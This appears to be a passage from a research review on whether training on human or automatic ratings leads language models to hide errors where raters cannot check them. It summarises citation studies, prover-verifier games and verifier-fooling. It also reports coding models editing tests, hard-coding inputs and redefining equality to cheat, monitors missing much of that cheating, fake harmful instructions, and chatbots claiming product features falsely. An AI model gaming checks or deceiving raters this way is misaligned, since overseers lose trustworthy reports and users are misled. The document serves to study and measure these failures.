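The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed, though Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative overall. They did not count pages that refused automated requests as failures. Such pages made up 6.6% to 17.0% of all addresses in a second experiment, depending on the model, and most belonged to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues found that nearly all were live in a real browser, but a rater without a subscription may still see only an abstract.

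A citation can link to a working, relevant page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in reports from 14 models for working links, relevant pages, and support for the claim. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its pages were relevant, but only 47.7% supported the claim. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the support rate fell from 79% to 17%, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed almost as high.

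An AI judge made these decisions, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its judgments. It gave a claim zero whether the page contradicted the claim or did not mention it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the scoring program also applied it to every preceding uncited sentence, so some failures may involve sentences that the source was not meant to support.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions. They compared their automatic classifier with human coders on 100 statements. The two disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those cases the coders found support that the classifier had missed. After correcting for such mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support from a cited page. An overview's accuracy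 was unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. A count of unsupported claims is therefore not a count of errors, because an unsupported claim may be true.

Earlier evaluations found similar problems. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that deep-research systems have a citation accuracy of 40–80% and often list links they never cite in the text, which makes an answer look better checked than it is.

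| Question | How to answer it | Results | What a rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for the page and for an archived copy | 3–13% of addresses seem invented | Click the link |
| Can the rater open it? | Request the page with the rater's own access | 5–18% of addresses fail, and others are blocked or paywalled | Click the link, then find another copy |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the text of the page | Support for 39–77% of claims from leading models | Read the page |

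Scoring methods that merge the three questions give misleading results. *AstaBench* (2025) instructs an AI judge that has only a reference's title to count it as support if the title seems relevant, so the judge can mark a claim as supported without having read the source. *CompareDR* (2026) uses separate verdicts for a source that contradicts the claim, too little material to decide, and a claim without a citation, and it does not treat a failed download as a contradiction.

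These studies mostly count faults in citations, which does not measure how often raters notice them. To measure that, an experimenter could replace a supporting page with a related page that lacks the claim, give the report to raters, and count how many object. Raters who click on a link will probably notice if the address is invented, but they may accept a working link to a relevant page that does not support the claim.

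### When the model changes what raters can check

Because the model writes each part, it can affect how verifiable that part is for a given rater, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. It can produce tangled code, as Wen and colleagues' trained model did, or leave out a source that the rater would have used.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation problems through deep-research systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. They distinguished claims that an agent's input did not support from claims that were faithful to the input but had missing or incomplete citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims. The rest were citation problems, which make claims harder to check but not necessarily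 false. These percentages are approximate, because they came from an automatic method that agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Sources can also be missing more often where checking matters most. Agnoli and colleagues found that 6.4% of AI Overviews for low-risk health questions cited nothing, compared with 17.6% for high-risk ones. They had no reference model, and the questions whose Overviews cited nothing were also longer, so this does not show that training caused the gap.

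A developer can score the verifiability of either the task before training or the finished outputs afterwards. To score the task, the developer lists what a correct answer needs, plants errors in answers by the reference model or an expert, and gives each requirement one verifiability score. This puts both models' errors on the same scale. To score finished outputs, the developer plants errors in the correct parts of what each model wrote, or measures their complexity and citations.

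Suppose a program needs 200 functions. In the reference model's version, raters catch 80% of errors in 100 functions and 20% in the other 100. The model gets 20 functions wrong in each group. After training, the model makes the same 40 errors in the same functions, but it writes half of the easily checked functions, including 10 of the wrong ones, in a tangled style, so raters catch only 20% of the errors in that half.

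| | Before training | After training, task scores | After training, scores of finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in checkable functions | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors in uncheckable functions | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Hidden share of errors | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Errors that raters would catch | 20 | 20 | 14 |

With task scores, the skew is zero and the developer misses the change, although raters now catch 14 errors instead of 20. With scores of the finished output, the skew is 25 points because the number of uncheckable functions grew from 100 to 150. No errors moved between the groups, and the error rate is still 20% in both, but the skew makes it look as if errors had moved into uncheckable functions.

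Omissions also don't show up in scores of the finished output. If a model skips a requirement, there is nothing to score, and if it drops a weak source, there is one fewer bad citation to count, so it could improve its citation score by citing less. Developers can find skipped requirements by checking the output against the task list, and missing citations by counting the claims that need a source instead of counting citations.

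The two sets of scores measure different things, so a developer should report both. Task scores show whether errors have moved between requirements that were easy to check from the start and those that were hard. Planting the same errors in both models' finished work shows whether the trained model's work has become harder to check. In the example, average verifiability across all functions would fall from 0.50 to 0.35. Because the planted errors go into correct functions, the developer cannot tell from this fall alone whether the work has become less clear in general or mainly where it contains errors. To find out, the developer also has to compare how often raters catch the trained model's real errors with how often they catch planted errors of the same type.

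## Does the pattern remain when difficulty is held equal?

Knowing how easily raters can check each part doesn't explain why errors gather where checking is poor, because those parts may also be the hardest to get right. The most direct way to find out whether difficulty is the cause is to compare the model with one trained to be truthful, with the same tasks and the same amount of training.

### Training on correct answers

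Wen and colleagues' control, in which the false positive rate rose much less, was a comparison of this kind. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell.

The programming half of this control is more convincing. Its only difference from the main experiment was that a program had to pass all the tests instead of the two simplest. Raters also became more confident, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The smaller rise therefore suggests that the gaps in the two-test reward produced the misleading programs.

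In the reading task, the control changed two things, because the new reward also ignored the model's argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure", which the study counted as disapproval. The lower false positive rate may therefore be due to weak writing, not honesty. The samples were also small. The initial model got about half of the original questions wrong, so each rate probably rests on 80 answers or fewer, with a margin of error of at least 11 points.

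### Correct answers that people cannot check

Training for correctness alone can make a model's work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A program rewarded the model only for final answers that matched a key. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though many still ended in the right answer.

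The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. To show raters equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, they drew up to 128 per problem from each version of the model and kept one of each where they could. Raters reliably told right from wrong in the original model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

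An answer key determined the model's reward, so a confusing explanation could not have increased it. Unreadable work therefore doesn't prove that a model learned to exploit its raters.

Kirchner and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve. So even a model trained to give true answers may make errors mostly where people are worst at checking its work. Accuracy doesn't directly measure verifiability, though, because it counts both wrong solutions that raters accepted and correct ones that they rejected. The problems were also grouped by each model version's own accuracy, so the groups may contain different problems from one version to the next.

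When to stop training also matters. Kirchner and colleagues say that stopping the correctness-only run earlier would have given them a less accurate but more legible model, and that they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. A developer who uses such a model as the reference should report the comparison at several points in training.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues added a second model to the training to keep solutions readable. This small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The large model, the *prover*, has a "helpful" role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against the new verifier.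 After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correctness alone.

The sneaky role is a known case of exploitation. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain only a subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 scored the solutions piece by piece, the average score rose from round to round, but the worst piece still scored very low. Removal can produce the same pattern, since a model that has lost its visible errors also leaves an isolated flaw in otherwise sound work, so the pattern is not enough to identify exploitation.

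Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is closest to ordinary RLHF. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct. This generally took longer in later rounds, as the verifier learned from earlier failures. People's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. But that comparison came from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

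### Questions that both models get wrong

Truth-trained models need an answer key for every training task. Wen and colleagues' main comparison needs no answer key during training. It holds difficulty equal by counting false positives only on questions that both models got wrong. The models are then compared on identical questions, although they may still make different errors on them.

Suppose a model can answer a question wrongly in two ways. Raters approve a visible error 10% of the time and a hidden error 95% of the time. Training turns most visible errors into correct answers and leaves hidden errors as common as before.

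| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 55% |
| Visible errors | 40% | 5% |
| Hidden errors | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate where both models are wrong | 53% | 86% |

If the model answers each question from scratch, both versions fail on about 36 questions in 100. On those questions the false positive rate rises by 33 points, although hidden errors are no more common and no harder to spot. The rise comes from selection bias. Of the trained model's answers, the comparison keeps only the wrong ones, and training has already removed most of the visible errors from that group.

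The bias disappears if each question can produce only one type of error. If half of the questions always produce visible errors and the rest always produce hidden ones, training removes many of the visible errors from the comparison, and raters then approve the remaining wrong answers equally often for both models. The method corrects for differences between questions, but not for differences between the errors that one question can produce. To correct for those too, a developer can sort the wrong answers by type of error before comparing approval rates.

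Wen and colleagues' results don't fit the example in the table. Correctness barely improved in their experiments, so visible errors did not turn into correct answers on any large scale. Removing visible errors could still explain part of the rise, as in the earlier example of a long output that stayed wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues drew many answers per problem, which reduces the number of problems that must be excluded because the answers are all correct or all incorrect. A model that usually solves a problem may still fail it once in 128 attempts. Even with this many answers, they had to exclude about a third of their problems in each round.

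### Matching parts by the reference model's failure rate

A developer can also run the reference model repeatedly on each part, record how often it fails, and compare checkable and uncheckable parts on which it fails equally often. This helps account for difficulty when, for example, most of the uncheckable parts are hard.

| Reference model's failure rate | Errors in checkable parts | Errors in uncheckable parts |
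|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 → 9 (180 parts) | 4 → 1 (20 parts) |
| 50% | 10 → 8 (20 parts) | 90 → 72 (180 parts) |
| All parts | 46 → 17 | 94 → 73 |

Training raised the share of errors in parts raters could not check from 67% to 81%. But it cut errors by three-quarters in the easier parts and by a fifth in the harder ones, whether or not raters could check them. With difficulty held equal, the raters' inability to check some parts explains none of the rise.

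The failure rates have to come from many attempts. Suppose instead that the developer runs the reference model once and keeps only the parts it fails. Most of the 46 checkable failures come from the easier group, where the model was unlucky, while nearly all of the 94 uncheckable failures come from the harder group. If the developer runs the same model again with no training in between, it fails about 27% of the selected checkable parts and 49% of the uncheckable ones. This is *regression to the mean*, and in this test it would look like errors moving to where raters cannot see them.

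Matching on the starting failure rate also doesn't account for how easily training fixes each error. Where an answer key exists, the developer can instead match on how often a model trained to give true answers still fails after training.

### Crossing difficulty with verifiability

Tasks that are hard to do are usually hard to check, but an experimenter can also choose tasks where this isn't so. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime number in turn takes 23 attempts, but a rater who is given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. The two factors are a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that makes an answer quick to check however long it took to find.

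An obscure fact can be easy for a model to state if the model knows it, but a rater may need hours to look it up. The experimenter has to make sure the model knows the fact, for example by putting it in a long document that the model receives and the rater has no time to read.

The next table gives illustrative error counts per 100 parts. The third column assumes that training fixes easy work faster than hard work and that checking makes no difference. The last column uses the earlier removal formula, with *β* = 3 and verifiabilities of 0.9 and 0.05.

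| Type of part | Before training | If only difficulty matters | If only checking matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact: easy to do, easy to check | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Obscure fact in a supplied document: easy to do, hard to check | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Puzzle with a certificate: hard to do, easy to check | 50 | 40 | 6 |
| Long argument: hard to do, hard to check | 50 | 40 | 46 |

Under both explanations, the model improves on well-known facts and remains unreliable on long arguments, so a developer who tested only those would learn little. The explanations differ on the obscure facts and the puzzles. If ratings drive the pattern, the model keeps making mistakes about the obscure facts, even though it has them in front of it, and becomes much better at puzzles.

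Puzzles and facts differ in other ways too, such as the skills they need and how often they occur in training data. A better test would use the same puzzles in two versions, one asking for a number's factors and the other asking only whether it is prime. The work is nearly the same, but only the first version gives the rater factors to multiply as a check. Since a yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, the experimenter should measure the reference model's failure rate separately for each version.

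### Tasks with no honest solution

If nobody can complete a task honestly, a model that seems to complete it must have done something else. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this idea to code in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software with many files, and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so for example a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told models to put the instructions first, so any program that passed the tests had broken the instructions. They also removed altered SWE-bench tasks that the original correct repair could still pass.

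OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests even though the prompt forbade it. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls so a function could give different answers to the same input, or redefined equality so every comparison succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues also had AI monitors look for cheating in records of the attempts. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where models cheated more. This resembles skew toward cheating that monitors miss, and the difficulty of the tasks cannot explain the passes. But the monitors did not affect any reward, so the cheating they missed cannot have caused the difference. The models also had more tools and larger codebases on SWE-bench, which gave them more ways to cheat.

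Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt, but on only 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Under loose prompts, some models may have assumed that the user mainly wanted the tests to pass. Under the strict prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated on 33% of the same tasks, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench figure fell to 9% when GPT-5 could hand the task to a human instead.

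*ImpossibleBench* measures how finished models behave, so it cannot show whether training made them cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested that in eight settings, including easy and hard LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test each. Models had three attempts and saw which tests they had failed. The easy problems had one of the three highest average cheating rates of all eight settings, although the hard problems should have produced more cheating if models cheat mainly because the honest work is hard.

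A program counted as cheating only if it passed all the valid tests as well as the wrong one, and a model that cannot solve a hard problem will often fail some of the valid tests. Less cheating on hard problems therefore doesn't mean that difficulty makes a model less inclined to cheat.

The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The cheating rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with coding. Some of this increase probably reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

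These results also make truth-trained models harder to use for comparison. All four pairs learned at least partly from mathematics and coding tasks with automatically checked answers, which should favour correct work, but a model may learn to exploit faults in the answer key. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the training runs of the commercial models they tested, so they cannot say how much of those models' cheating came from exploits that training had rewarded.

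### Faked answers before and after preference training

Another way to hold difficulty equal is to give one model the same requests before and after preference training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in a study of models that answer harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but don't work. One model described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. People without expertise cannot easily detect these fakes, and the answers fooled every automatic judge of the text that the researchers tried.

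The researchers let models choose between refusing, complying and faking, and gave an example of each. They compared versions of two open models, Tülu-3 and MiroThinker, trained only on example answers with versions then trained with direct preference optimization. The models chose to fake slightly more often before the preference training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Preference training did not measurably teach these models to fake, although raters would have had trouble catching a fake. But a nonsignificant result from two model families cannot rule out a modest effect, and choosing from a list of options differs from making errors in ordinary work. The study also found large differences within some model families, without a clear cause.

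### How current the evidence is

None of the truth-trained, both-wrong, impossible-task or checkpoint results above comes from a model released in 2026. Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues name are from 2025. Greenblatt's observations of Claude Opus 4.6 are more recent, but he did not hold difficulty equal.

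Tests with impossible tasks are the easiest to repeat on newer models, because they require only ordinary access to the model. Comparing the model with one trained for truth requires a second training run. Matching requires many answers from a version of the model saved before rating-based training, and companies seldom release such versions of their commercial systems. Outsiders can do more with open model families such as Tülu-3, whose developers have published intermediate versions.

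The older results may not apply to current models. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while newer OpenAI models improved less over their predecessors.

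## Do errors move when the raters' means of checking change?

Comparing equally difficult parts works only if developers can measure difficulty well. They can avoid that problem by keeping the tasks the same and changing what raters can check.

In the 400-part example, raters could check the 200 parts in group A but not the 200 in group B, and training on their ratings left 10 errors in A and 40 in B. Suppose the developer trains a second policy from the same starting model, this time with raters whose tools let them check B but not A.

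| | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 |
| Raters can check A | 10 | 40 |
| Raters can check B, if difficulty explains the pattern | 10 | 40 |
| Raters can check B, if the ratings explain the pattern | 40 | 10 |

If B contains harder work, giving the raters new tools won't make that work easier, and most errors will still be in B. If the errors switch groups, difficulty cannot be the reason, because both policies worked on the same parts. We can't tell these explanations apart from the skew of a single policy, since both lead to 10 and 40.

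If errors moved when the raters' means of checking changed, that would show that the ratings shaped the pattern, but not that the model learned to mislead anyone. We would expect the same movement whether training eliminated only the errors that raters catch (removal) or favoured errors that they miss (placement).

Wen and colleagues' programming control was a simple version of this experiment, because it replaced a reward based on two tests with one based on all the tests. Other researchers have changed the checker more deliberately.

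### Planting a fault in an automatic checker

An automatic checker is the easiest rater to change, because the experimenter can decide exactly which mistakes it makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these sums perfectly, so the researchers could train the models with a deliberately faulty checker and still measure their true accuracy.

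Some of the checker's faults were random, such as accepting half of all wrong answers, chosen by chance. Others were systematic, such as accepting any answer that contained a particular word, or any number close enough to the right one. A policy can learn to include the word, but it can't influence which wrong answers the checker accepts by chance.

| Fault in the checker | Correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers, OLMo3-7B |
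|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accuracy was 1.5 to 13.5 points lower with the random faults. With the "python" fault, the policies almost stopped getting sums right. They replaced their usual working with something that resembled a Python program, followed by a made-up number presented as its output. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic, but they stopped improving because the checker accepted nearly everything. The difficulty of the sums cannot explain these differences, since the sums were the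 same in every run and the experimenters had picked the words.

Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast between the two words by the kind of answer that each tends to appear in. They define the *conditional advantage* of a phrase *t* as

*C*(*t*) = average of *A**(*y*) over all answers *y* that contain *t*

where *A**(*y*) measures how much better an answer is than the policy's other attempts at the same question, according to a perfect checker. They then planted faults for about 60 three-word phrases, one per training run. Four of them show the pattern.

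| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both tended to appear in worse answers, to about the same degree. But "reason step by" was common enough at the start for training to reinforce it, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the policy learned to do the sums without it. So the damage depended on what the policy already tended to write as well as on the checker's fault.

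The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts before training is a poor guide to how accurate the trained policy will be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it finished with lower accuracy. A one-sided fault probably teaches a policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

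When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure depends on whether answers are truly correct, not on how often the checker errs. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer containing the word then earned 0.5 on average, less than honest arithmetic earns once a policy gets more than half of the sums right. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the policies began with only about a fifth of the sums right, when exploiting the fault still earned more.

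A policy can also miss a fault altogether. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. *Checking the Checkers* reviews a study in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. If errors don't move when a developer weakens the checker, the policy may not have found the weakness yet.

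Policies also adapted to unfair rejections. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and the OLMo policy repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then gained reward by improving at arithmetic, though they wrote their answers in an odd form, so adapting to the rater is not always exploitation in the sense used here.

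Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker for one training step in ten restored most of the accuracy lost with the "Certainly" fault, but preventing collapse with the "python" fault took one step in two. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with correct work. Because a habit learned under one checker can persist after a change to another, an experimenter who wants to compare raters should train a separate policy for each kind of rater, starting from the same model.

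### Tests that miss particular mistakes

The tests for a programming problem typically miss particular mistakes in particular programs, which is a more common fault than accepting everything that contains a certain word. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this kind of fault using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, had already generated about 105 more tests per problem.

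Zhang trained two sets of policies from the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding one set for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Both sets were trained on the same problems for 400 steps, with the same five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score every policy on 292 problems that were not used in training.

The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the extra tests. On the new problems, the policies trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the smallest gap that would count as a real loss. A developer who looked only at training reward would have seen an advantage that did not carry over to new problems.

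The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs, but the overall share of such programs did not grow detectably during training, or in a continuation to 800 steps. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and recorded how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These rates predicted well on which problems the tests would later reward faulty programs (a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for difficulty). On problems that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

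One reason may be the training algorithm, which samples eight attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only suspect programs were reinforced. The flaws also differed from problem to problem. In the largest persistent group of genuinely wrong rewarded programs, all 55 were different. Unlike "python", these mistakes gave the policy no single trick that would work on every problem.

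Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged only 47.6% to be actually wrong. In the other cases, the tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, or ran out of time. The share judged wrong was 68.8% under Zhang's first set of rules, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

Errors may have moved a little. On 47 new problems with weak original tests, the policies trained on the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the rest. But Zhang ran this comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the gap, and the result did not clearly replicate in two other model families.

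These results seem to conflict with the removal view, which predicts that better tests will eliminate the errors that weaker ones miss, but they are weak evidence against it because the training barely improved the policies. On new MBPP problems, both sets gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points over the starting model, which left little change to compare. The results do weaken the idea that incomplete tests quickly teach a model to hide its errors. They don't contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that people became easier to mislead, because nobody in Zhang's experiment had to judge a program by reading it.

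Two other comparisons in *Checking the Checkers* are closer to the exchange of A and B in the opening example. On a set of logic puzzles, policies listed the expected answers instead of working out the rule behind them, and the gap between their reward and their true performance grew. The gap stayed near zero when the checker also tested the answer on an altered version of the same puzzle. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the share of new checklist credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

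### Showing raters the consequences

People often have to rate advice before they see its results. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a television has a certain feature, the customer may be delighted with the answer, then disappointed when the television arrives without it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on ratings given after the outcome would make a chatbot more truthful.

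In Liang and colleagues' main set-up, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature and could choose among three. The chatbot could see a table of the products' details, but the customer had to ask. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had decided whether to buy and found out whether the purchase had the required feature. That outcome was simulated, but it did not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the second version could not raise its rating by creating false hopes.

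Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings in both conditions. In a separate check, its preference matched the majority verdict of 30 people in all ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

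They then had 200 people each use one of the two finished chatbots in a shopping scenario.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although customers did much better with it.

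Difficulty does not explain the first chatbot's errors well. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction and controlled what it knew about the cheapest product. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the chatbot claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information did not mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. They also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model believed, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. This is placement, because false claims became more common where the customer could not check them and would like hearing them.

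Showing raters the outcome did not end the problem. Liang and colleagues give an example of failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 had them, and the details of a third, at $584, did not specify whether its racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that they were. The chatbot trained on later ratings recommended the $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one. During training, customers had learned whether their own purchase was suitable, but not whether a cheaper product would have done as well, so they still could not check the claim that the second chatbot got wrong. One example can't show how often this happened, but it fits the prediction that errors move to what raters can't check.

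### Randomizing the raters' tools

*RLHS* changed when raters gave their verdicts and used simulated raters for training. A fuller experiment would use human raters and change which kinds of error they can catch. Economists have applied the same logic to tax by changing what the authorities can check.

Suppose a model writes short technical reports, each containing code, cited claims, and steps of a written argument. The experimenter randomly assigns raters to three groups. The first group sees only the report, the second can also run the code on any input, and the third can also open every cited page. Neither tool helps with the argument, which serves as a control. All raters get the same time per report, because otherwise an effect of extra time might be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

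The experimenter trains separate policies on each group's ratings, with the same starting model and tasks. Experts who don't know which group's ratings a policy was trained on then check every part of its reports without a time limit. The results form a table of three rater groups by three kinds of part, and the four readings predict different numbers for it.

The table below assumes that the starting model makes 20 errors per 100 parts of each kind, and that raters catch 80% of errors with the right tool and 10% without it. The other assumptions differ by reading:

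- Difficulty: training fixes code fastest and arguments slowest, whatever the raters can check.
- Removal: the earlier formula applies, with *β* = 3.
- Neglect: errors are inversely proportional to effort. The policy divides its effort equally if raters have no tool, and otherwise spends 60% of it on the parts they can check and 20% on each of the others.
- Placement: the same formula applies, but raters also object to 30% of correct parts, perhaps because honest work admits gaps. Without the right tool, they therefore object to correct work more often than to errors.

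| Reading | Raters' tool | Errors per 100 code parts | Errors per 100 cited claims | Errors per 100 argument steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | None | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| | Runs code | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| | Opens citations | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Removal | None | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| | Runs code | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| | Opens citations | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Neglect | None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | Runs code | 11 | 33 | 33 |
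| | Opens citations | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| Placement | None | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| | Runs code | 5 | 31 | 31 |
| | Opens citations | 31 | 5 | 31 |

If difficulty explains where errors occur, the raters' tools make no difference. On the other readings, code has the fewest errors when raters can run it, and citations have the fewest when raters can open them. Citation errors in the group whose raters can run code help to identify neglect. Under neglect, they rise to 33, from 20 in the group with no tool, but under removal and placement they don't change. Removal leaves fewer errors in unchecked parts than the starting model's 20, while placement leaves more.

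Real results will probably mix these patterns. A policy that can no longer win approval with faulty code might compensate by adding impressive citations, and citation errors would then rise only in the group that runs code. Neglect would produce the same rise, so experts would have to examine the errors themselves to distinguish placement from neglect.

The tools may not work as planned, because some raters will ignore them and others will spend so long opening sources that they hardly read the argument. The experimenter should therefore plant the same known errors in all three groups' reports and measure how many each group catches in each kind of part. If the groups catch the same share, the tools have not changed verifiability and the experiment provides no evidence about difficulty. The comparison should still count every rater in their randomly assigned group, because if the experimenter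 dropped those who ignored the tools, the raters who remain might be more careful.

The experts should count the claims that need a source, not the citations. They should also record whether the tests run on the code were faulty, since Zhang's audit found that many apparent errors were faults in the checker.

### Why training runs are the sample

Each policy might write thousands of reports, but they aren't independent results, because they all share whatever habits the policy picked up in training. Checking more of them gives a more accurate picture of that policy, but it doesn't show whether another training run whose raters had the same tool would have led to the same habits.

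Training runs can end very differently even when the only planned difference between them is the random seed. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten such runs, which trained policies on mathematics with an AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of them collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge approved. An experimenter who had trained one policy with this judge and one with a better judge could easily have seen no difference, or a huge one.

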